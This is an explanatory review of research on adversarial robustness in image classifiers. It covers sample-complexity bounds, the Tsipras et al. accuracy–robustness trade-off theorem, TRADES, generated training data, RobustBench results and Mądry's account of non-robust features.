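For the second answer, Li uses a result from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper also studies two classes with centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, but here $\theta$ is a list of $d$ different numbers, each typically about 1 in size, and the noise is proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A robust classifier exists for this task, but it is hard to learn because the learner doesn't know $\theta$ and has to estimate it from examples.

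Suppose $d$ is 3,072 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5. A learner with one labelled example can use it as the weights of a linear classifier, flipping its sign if it comes from the second class. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so it largely cancels out of the score, and the classifier is more than 99% accurate.

An attacker who can change every number by 0.5 shifts the score by $0.5\,\|w\|_1$, as in Goodfellow's arithmetic. Here the noise in the weights adds up instead of canceling. It makes $\|w\|_1$ more than four times as large as it would be if the learner knew $\theta$, and robust accuracy is only about 1%. If the learner averages a dozen examples instead, most of the noise disappears and robust accuracy rises above 99%.

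In general, if the noise is just low enough for one example to give 99% standard accuracy, the number of examples $n$ needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$ and moderate budgets $\varepsilon$. For a fixed budget, the requirement grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

The lower limit holds for every learning method. After $n$ examples, the learner has an estimate of $\theta$, and an attacker who has seen the same examples can compute the same estimate. The attacker subtracts it from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. The learner then can't tell the two classes apart. The attack fails only once there are enough examples that the estimate is too large for the attacker's perturbation budget.

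The same perturbation works against every model trained on those examples, so adversarial examples also transfer between models in this task. But the proof doesn't cover models trained on different examples, and Szegedy and colleagues had found transfer between those too.

Some kinds of data do not require extra examples for robustness. In Schmidt and colleagues' second task, every number is either $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a fixed layer that does similar rounding greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

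Their experiments on photographs fit the idea that there is too little training data. A CIFAR-10 network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

Li also mentions that unlabelled data help. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) explain this by splitting robust error into two parts. The first measures whether the prediction is right, which requires labels, and the second measures whether the prediction stays the same when the input changes a little, which doesn't.

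If this answer is correct, robustness requires more data, and adding data should raise both standard and robust accuracy. It may not always do so, since *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which extra data lower a robust model's standard accuracy.

### Training on generated images

Since 2023 the best evidence for the second answer has come from artificial images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make up to 50 million extra CIFAR-10 images. They trained the same network for the same length of time with different numbers of these images. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

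| Generated images | Best standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint | Robust accuracy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Standard and robust accuracy rose together, as the second answer predicts. The extra images also eliminated robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. The same network improved little beyond 500,000 images, but a larger one trained for longer reached 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy.

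The generator had learned only from CIFAR-10. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers any procedure that starts from $n$ real examples, including one that first trains a generator on them. If generated images add ten points of robust accuracy, then the original data were enough for those ten points, and earlier training methods had failed to get them. The result supports Li's fourth answer at least as much as his second.

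Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the loss with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated. More data shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, their fit levels off at a robust accuracy near 90%, close to what the three people scored.

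They estimated that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This is a very rough guess, because it is nearly a billion times as much computation as their best network used. That network, which still leads the RobustBench ranking, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a standard accuracy of 93.68%.

More data without adversarial training seems to help much less. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only about 3 percentage points in the success rate of attacks. The attacks included visible masks and style changes and had no perturbation budget, so this is only indirect evidence about small perturbations.

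### A proof that robustness needs no extra data

Two proofs from 2026 seem at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) shows that in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had proved this slightly earlier for tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists.

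In both papers, the number of examples depends on the VC dimension of the family of classifiers. This is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and for linear classifiers with 3,072 inputs it is 3,073. To reach an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ when a perfect classifier exists, both kinds of learning need on the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC dimension} + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

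examples. This guarantee covers every possible source of data, including the hardest. The task of Schmidt and colleagues is unusually easy for an ordinary learner, who needs one example where the general guarantee would ask for thousands. Demanding robustness takes away that luck, but it doesn't make the worst case worse. For photographs, the general guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a large gap.

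The method behind the proofs may matter more for practice. Ordinary adversarial training picks one classifier that withstands attacks on the training data, and on some tasks this provably fails no matter how many examples it gets. The method in both papers trains many classifiers this way, each on a random selection of the examples, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier may misclassify some altered versions of an image, but different classifiers fail on different versions, so most of the votes are usually right for any one version. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether this would make real networks more robust.

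The method can require a lot of computation because the number of classifiers to train can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Montasser proved that for some families, no method built on repeated robust training can avoid this.

### Too much computation

The third answer is that the data contain enough information but no efficient method can use it. Li builds an example from two sources of data that a learner can tell apart with unlimited computation but not with any efficient algorithm. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers from one of the sources, plus one number, $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, that reveals the label.

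An ordinary learner reads the extra number and is always right. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ sets that number to zero. The other $d$ numbers still contain the label, and the two sources are far enough apart that small changes can't make one look like the other. But no efficient learner can do better than guessing from those $d$ numbers.

Li has to assume that such sources exist. Bubeck and colleagues had constructed a pair of them and proved the pair hard for algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, a class that includes gradient descent and logistic regression. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues then based a similar result on a standard cryptographic assumption in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018).

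A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string of bits, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. In the cryptographic version of the task, one class consists of a 0 followed by the generator's output, and the other of a 1 followed by truly random bits. The first bit gives the label until an attacker changes it. If the seed has 128 bits, a robust classifier could compute all $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible outputs and check whether the rest of the input is close to one of them. A secret key to the generator makes this check quick, but the learner can't work out the key from examples.

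In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan noticed that the key helps only if the attacker changes very few bits. They used error-correcting codes to build tasks whose robust classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits but is still hard to learn. They also found tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none can run efficiently, so their version of the list has five possibilities.

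In these tasks, a learner with unlimited computing power could achieve both standard and robust accuracy, but an efficient learner can achieve only the first. Ignoring the fragile clue wouldn't help the efficient learner, because it can't use the robust one.

Li says it's hard to argue that this third possibility is wrong, but he finds the artificiality of the examples "a bit worrying". People can see robustly, but he points out that human brains have had much longer than a neural network to become good at it. He also thinks the hypothesis is nearly impossible to check. That is true of proving it, since years of failure can't show that no efficient method exists, but finding one would refute it.

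Degwekar and colleagues give a better reason for doubt. They proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that nobody can efficiently learn would yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on such functions. Getting one from ordinary image classification would be very surprising, so they suggest that robust classifiers for natural tasks can probably be learned.

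They acknowledge a gap in their argument. They count a task as hard only if a single attack reduces every efficient learner to guessing. CIFAR-10 is not hard in that sense, because guessing would give 10% and the best network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Neither the hardness results nor the optimistic converse applies to a task in which efficient methods achieve most of the possible robust accuracy and then improve more slowly.

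### A method that nobody has found yet

Li's section on the fourth answer reads, in full, "To be determined...?" Results since then have been fairly favorable to that answer. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues called their 47% the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Five years later Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% without any new photographs and under a stronger set of attacks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training improves further when the classifier learns to match a diffusion model's internal representations as well as training on its images.

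If the fourth answer is right, making a model robust need not reduce its accuracy. The progress so far doesn't prove this, because methods could keep improving for years and still reach one of the other limits.

Li leaves out the explanation that networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns in their data. A group at MIT had published it five months earlier, in May 2019. Li's own examples contain many such patterns, including the slight shift across all 3,072 numbers in the first and the extra number in the third. He added them by hand to show that certain tasks can exist, whereas the MIT group claimed to have found such patterns in real photographs.

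## The 2018 NeurIPS tutorial: robustness costs accuracy

If Li's fourth answer is right, a model can be both robust and accurate. Mądry and Kolter presented a less hopeful view a year before his lecture, in a tutorial at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In their slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, they ask whether making a model robust also improves its performance on ordinary data.

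The slides plot standard accuracy over about 80,000 training steps, and the adversarially trained network does worse than the ordinary one. There was good reason to expect it to do better. Researchers often train image classifiers on altered copies of their images, such as flipped or cropped ones, because this improves accuracy on new images. Adversarial training chooses the most confusing alteration within the budget, so it could be an "ultimate" version of the same trick. Aleksander Mądry, who taught this part, asks where the "consistent" gap between the two networks comes from and answers with a "no free lunch" theorem that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness "can exist".

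Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved the theorem and also measured the gap. Mądry was one of them. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training (the min-max objective) with different $\ell_\infty$ budgets gave these results:

| Budget | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
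|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Training on half clean and half attacked images didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

The theorem proves that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness exists for certain mathematically constructed data. The measured gap supports a trade-off for the networks that people currently know how to train. The loss would be permanent only if the trade-off existed in photographs themselves, so that no classifier of photographs could ever be both very accurate and very robust, and neither the theorem nor the gap establishes this.

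### One strong clue and many weak ones

In the theorem, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input consists of one strong clue, $x_1$, and $d$ weak clues:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

When $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of any one weak clue gives the right label only 54% of the time. The average of 900 such clues has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.033$, so its sign is wrong only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label. The average alone therefore gives a standard accuracy of about 99.9%.

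An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak clue from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. A classifier that averages the weak clues then has an accuracy of about 0.1%, because the average almost always has the wrong sign. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong clue, which is $+1$ or $-1$. If $p = 0.95$, a classifier that uses only the strong clue has standard and robust accuracies of 95%.

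Li's example of a task with no robust classifier had only weak clues. Adding the strong clue lets a classifier become robust by ignoring the weak ones, but this lowers its standard accuracy by about five points.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no clever combination of the clues avoids this. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$,

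$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof depends on how the classifier handles conflicts between the strong clue and the weak ones. Let $B$ be the probability that it follows the strong clue when the weak clues come from the opposite class. Let $A$ be the probability that it goes against both when they agree. On ordinary data the two conflict only if the strong clue is wrong, so

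$$\text{standard error} = pA + (1-p)B$$

After the attack, the weak clues have exactly the distribution of the wrong class. They now conflict with the strong clue whenever the strong clue is right, and agree with it whenever it is wrong:

$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = pB + (1-p)A$$

Multiplying the standard error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $pB + \frac{p^2}{1-p}A$. Since $p$ is at least one half, this product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which proves the bound.

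When $p = 0.95$, the strong clue conflicts with the weak ones in 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can get at most a fifth of those inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak clues in at least four fifths of them. The attack creates a conflict in 95% of inputs. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the natural ones, so it follows the weak clues just as often, and its robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. The limit is 76% at 96% standard accuracy and 95% at 95%, which a classifier can reach by using the strong clue alone. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points.

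More data wouldn't help, because the bound also covers a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. Ordinary training is also working correctly here, because there, as Mądry and Kolter put it, "all correlation is good correlation". Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak clues are slightly stronger, a linear support vector machine trained in the ordinary way gets more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it ignores the weak clues, and both accuracies are $p$.

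The example also explains transfer. Models trained on this task all learn to use the same weak clues, so the same shift fools all of them, even if they learned from different examples. The proof by Schmidt and colleagues did not cover that last case.

To get evidence from real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only the strongly correlated pixels. When they trained an ordinary classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels, it was robust without adversarial training. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. This fits the theorem, though the task is very simple and the model is linear. Tsipras and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the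 weak correlations could be accidents of a finite training set.

The trade-off disappears if $p = 1$, because the strong clue then gives perfect standard and robust accuracy. People are the obvious evidence that photographs contain such a strong clue, as in Li's lecture. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle clues that people ignore. A person would then resemble the 95% classifier. The reply is fair, but it shows only that photographs could contain useful brittle clues.

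### Alternating intervals

The trade-off in Chan's lecture comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which gives a simpler example with a single input value. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates from one interval of length $\varepsilon$ to the next.

A classifier that knows the intervals has a standard accuracy of 100%. Its robust accuracy is 0%, because a move of $\varepsilon$ takes any point into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets 50% on both. A third classifier could use the accurate rule on part of the line and answer "positive" on the rest. Enlarging the part where it always answers "positive" raises robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy by the same amount, apart from small effects where the two parts meet.

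Zhang and colleagues then split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% standard and 45.8% robust accuracy, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error 41.5%. Every classifier's error can be split this way, and the split doesn't imply a trade-off, since both parts can be zero on suitable data. But on the alternating intervals, lowering one raises the other.

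Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign is the predicted label, and let $\phi$ be a loss, such as the logistic loss, that is large when its argument is negative. TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\;\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) \;+\; \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\;\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the network if its score for some nearby $x'$ disagrees with its score for $x$, whether or not the prediction for $x$ is correct. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. On the alternating intervals, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the accurate classifier, and a very small $\lambda$ leads to the constant answer.

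In practice, robust accuracy has risen by much more than standard accuracy has fallen. On RobustBench, the TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points higher than the 44.04% of a network with the same architecture from Mądry and colleagues. Its standard accuracy is about two points lower, at 84.92% compared with 87.14%.

### When the attack changes the right answer

In the interval example, a point that moves into the next interval belongs to the other class. The perfect classifier counts as "fooled" even though it labels the new point correctly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) make this objection to the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They call the argument questionable because the attacker may change the true label.

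They are right, given the statistics of that task. Suppose the strong clue is $+1$ and an attacker has shifted the 900 weak clues to the typical values of the negative class. The strong clue favours the positive label by 19 to 1, but the weak clues outweigh it, and the combined odds favour the negative label by more than three million to one.

Whether this objection defeats the theorem depends on who decides the true label. A perturbed photograph of a panda still has the label "panda" because people decide the label, whatever a statistician could infer from the faint patterns. If the weak clues stand for patterns that people ignore, then the attack doesn't change the label in the sense that matters for photographs. The objection is therefore decisive for the intervals, where the label depends only on position, but not for the clues.

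Stutz and colleagues also looked for a trade-off in experiments. They distinguished attacks by whether the altered image stays on the data manifold, the low-dimensional set of images that the data can contain. To know this set exactly, they made their own images by taking the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating them. They then ran an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack on networks and searched the manifold for the image closest to each attacked one. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly straight off the manifold.

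They then built an attack that could change only the position, shear, scale and rotation of a letter, so every result was an image the data could contain. When this attack succeeds, it has found an ordinary mistake by searching for one. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the attack's success rate both fell. Training on the attack's images also improved accuracy on normal test images, especially when there were few training images. This fits the two-spheres experiment, where robustness also rose with accuracy.

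For ordinary pixel attacks on ordinarily trained networks, the success rate hardly changed as the test error fell. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) had reported that more accurate models were less robust, based on 18 ImageNet models. On its fitted curve, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to an adversarial example drops from about 0.046 for a model with 60% accuracy to 0.016 for one with 80%. Stutz and colleagues point out that those models differed in architecture and training, whereas they varied only the amount of data. Their comparison is better controlled, but it uses much simpler images.

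Adversarial training did reduce accuracy on some of their data sets. They explain that attacked images lie off the manifold, so the network has to learn to handle strange noise patterns in addition to the actual task. On the letters, adversarial training matched the accuracy of ordinary training when it had about 1.5 to 2 times as many images. This suggests that the loss of accuracy came from too little data, but under the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, more data should not remove it.

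### How far apart the classes are

A trade-off like the one on the intervals requires images of different classes to lie within reach of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do by finding, for each training and test image, the closest training image with a different label. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ distances were as follows, where Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with only a few broad classes:

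| Data set | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

They left out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. An attack can turn two images into the same image only if they are at most two budgets apart. Every distance in the table is at least three budgets, and the smallest on CIFAR-10 is almost seven.

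If whole classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from an input to the set of all possible images of each class, and picks the closest class. A cat picture has distance 0 to the cats and at least $2r$ to every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier still picks "cat". Yang and colleagues add that this classifier is also smooth, meaning that its scores change slowly around each image. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

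The theorem is correct, but the measurements don't quite support the conclusion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images of a class, while they measured only a sample. This difference matters more than they suggest, because two images are far apart under the $\ell_\infty$ norm if even one pixel value differs a lot, so almost any two unrelated photographs will pass the test.

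Data from the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass this test. With 900 weak clues, the difference between two inputs from different classes in each clue is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the distance between the inputs is the largest of these differences. In a sample as big as CIFAR-10, the closest pair from different classes would typically be about 3.2 apart, which is 16 times the attacker's limit of 0.2. Yet the trade-off provably exists on that task. The two classes overlap, but so rarely that no realistic sample would contain an overlapping pair.

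There is also some direct evidence of overlap at the usual budget. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack on a robust CIFAR-10 network can change some images so much that they no longer fit their labels. Measuring distances between photographs in the data set can't detect this, because the attacked images aren't in it. A classifier that kept the original label for every attacked image would count as robust but would disagree with people.

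Large distances between samples rule out the simplest version of the trade-off, in which the benchmark contains nearly identical pictures with different labels. The trade-off could still come from weak clues spread over many pixels.

### A cost of limited data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) assume that a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists, and ask why adversarial training could still reduce accuracy. They find an answer in linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs.

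Suppose there are three inputs, and the true weights for the first two are 1 and 0. Both of these inputs are zero in the only training example, so it gives no information about their weights. Of the sets of weights that fit the data, the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length. It therefore sets both unknown weights to 0, which is correct for the second input but not the first.

Now add a correctly labelled example with the inputs $(1, 1, 0)$. It reveals that the two weights add up to 1, and the solution with the smallest length is 0.5 for each. The first weight has improved, but the second has become worse. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the variances of the first two inputs, the expected squared error changes from

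$$\lambda_1 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac14(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$$

With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, it goes up from 1 to 2.75, even though the added example was correct. Adversarial training also adds examples and can do harm in the same way. The harm disappears once there are enough examples to determine every weight. In this account, the loss of accuracy comes from limited data combined with a learner whose rule for choosing among solutions doesn't suit the task.

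Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. As they added labelled images, the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank, and they suggest it could vanish with unlimited data. But Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. With few images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, mostly on MNIST, and as the training set grew, the improvement shrank and then became a loss.

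Theoretical work by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile the two results. On simple tasks with a weak attacker, the gap can first grow with more data and then shrink to nothing, but it never closes if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so it is risky to conclude from it that the gap would close, or that it would persist, with unlimited data.

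A more practical test is to supply extra data. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a second network then trains robustly on everything. For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this makes a model robust without any loss of standard accuracy. With 500,000 extra images on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, networks of one architecture gave these results:

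| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both accuracies and removed roughly half of the loss. But they also helped the ordinary network, so a fair comparison is between 91.8% and that network's 96.4%, a gap of 4.6 points.

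The effect on accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, adversarial training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. A camera can easily produce a rotated photograph, so this result agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found for changes that stay on the manifold. Robustness doesn't seem to reduce accuracy in general, though robustness to small arbitrary changes in every pixel often does.

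Yang and colleagues also trace the loss to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.51%. So the network was both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on.

Mądry and Kolter had shown the same kind of gap in the tutorial and written that regularisation didn't seem to help. Yang and colleagues got better results with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and with plain adversarial training, dropout improved only standard accuracy. Since a standard regulariser could raise both numbers, the networks were evidently still some way from any strict trade-off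 that photographs might impose.

### Robust and ordinary models today

The figures below show how much of the accuracy loss remains. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The first three rows come from an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, and the rest come from Bunzel's July 2026 comparison.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
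| CIFAR-10, robust and ordinary networks combined | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, most accurate ordinary model | 99.50% | not reported |
| ImageNet, most robust model | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, most accurate ordinary model | 91.00% | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, the size of the accuracy loss depends heavily on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The most robust network is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary network that RobustBench lists, but almost six points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the robust network is larger than the listed one and was trained on 300 million generated images, while the best ordinary model has a different architecture. The combined system has higher standard accuracy than the listed network because it includes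 an ordinary network of its own.

The drop in accuracy is larger on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compares ordinary and adversarial training on the same three architectures. Their standard accuracies were 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% with ordinary training, and about 10 points lower with adversarial training.

The robust accuracy of 62.12% is probably a little too high. That model uses MeanSparse, which filters out small variations in a trained network's internal values. On RobustBench, a stronger attack lowered the robust accuracy of a MeanSparse model from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. A stronger attack also lowered the robust accuracy of a MeanSparse model for CIFAR-10 by about two points.

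The loss in standard accuracy can disappear when the perturbation budget is small. For CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, Bunzel lists a model with 95.51% standard and 87.28% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 0.17 points higher than that of the closest ordinary architecture for which he could find a published figure. The architectures match only approximately, so this suggests no clear loss rather than a gain.

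Progress since the tutorial is better evidence of the cause than any single gap. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.86 points and a boundary error of 43.10 under RobustBench's attacks. Today's most robust network has 6.32 and 19.97, so both have fallen by about half. A better training method can't shrink a trade-off that is inherent in the photographs. Most of the loss Mądry showed his audience must therefore have come from the methods, networks and data of the time.

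New defences haven't removed the remaining loss of accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a "modest decrease" in standard accuracy, which it calls common in adversarial training. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still cites Tsipras and colleagues for a conflict between robustness and accuracy "under certain data distributions", and links the trade-off to the features that a model learns. Whether photographs have such a distribution depends on whether they contain weak clues that ordinary networks need for their last few points of accuracy. The theorem assumes such clues, and none of the replies to it tested whether photographs contain them.

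## MIT lectures, 2018-2019: models use predictive features that people do not see

In May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested whether photographs contain the kind of weak clues that Tsipras and colleagues had assumed. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reported that photographs do contain such clues, and that adversarial perturbations work by reversing them. Mądry co-wrote the paper, and the result changed how he taught the subject. He gave different explanations of why adversarial examples exist in two MIT lectures, one before the paper and one after.

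### Before and after the paper

Mądry gave the first lecture on 14 March 2018 in MIT's *6.883 Science of Deep Learning*, a graduate course he taught with Konstantinos Daskalakis. The lecture notes open with the pig and the airliner. Two teaching assistants, Andrew Ilyas and Dimitris Tsipras, later revised them. The revised notes cite work from 2019, but not the features paper.

In these notes, Mądry and colleagues briefly mention linearity as "one hypothesis." They put more weight on the argument that ordinary training includes no adversary, so there is no reason to expect it to produce robust models. They add that the perturbations that fool a model lie in a small part of the space around each image, and cite Tramèr and colleagues, who measured only about 50 independent adversarial directions.

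The second lecture is from a later MIT course, *Topics in Deployable ML*. In the lecture slides, titled *Machine Learning*, Mądry first repeats the older argument and much of the 2018 NeurIPS tutorial. He then says that none of this explains why the perturbations exist or why they transfer. He groups the earlier explanations, including high dimension and network architecture, under the single theme that adversarial examples are "aberrations".

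Mądry asks students to consider the task from the learner's side. His slides rename "dog" and "cat" as "tap" and "toc", because the names and pictures have no meaning for a learning algorithm trained only for accuracy. The algorithm has no basis for separating predictive patterns a person would call real from those a person would call noise. One of his closing takeaways is that "adversarial examples arise from non-robust features in the data". He also gave a lecture with the same title at Stanford, with the features paper on its reading list.

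The later slides go further than the 2018 notes, claiming that training encourages networks to use fragile patterns because they improve accuracy. This would fill a gap in Goodfellow's account, which didn't explain why training makes networks so sensitive to changes that people don't notice.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It could measure how furry an animal looks, or it could add up faint patterns from every corner of the image. For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label by at least some positive amount $\rho$:

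$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if a correlation of at least $\gamma > 0$ survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but under attack its correlation with the label becomes negative.

In an example from the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong clue is right 95% of the time, each weak clue has a mean of $0.1y$, and the attacker can change every number by 0.2.

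| Feature | Correlation with the label | Correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|
| the strong clue | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| one weak clue | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| the average of 900 weak clues | 0.95 | −0.95 |

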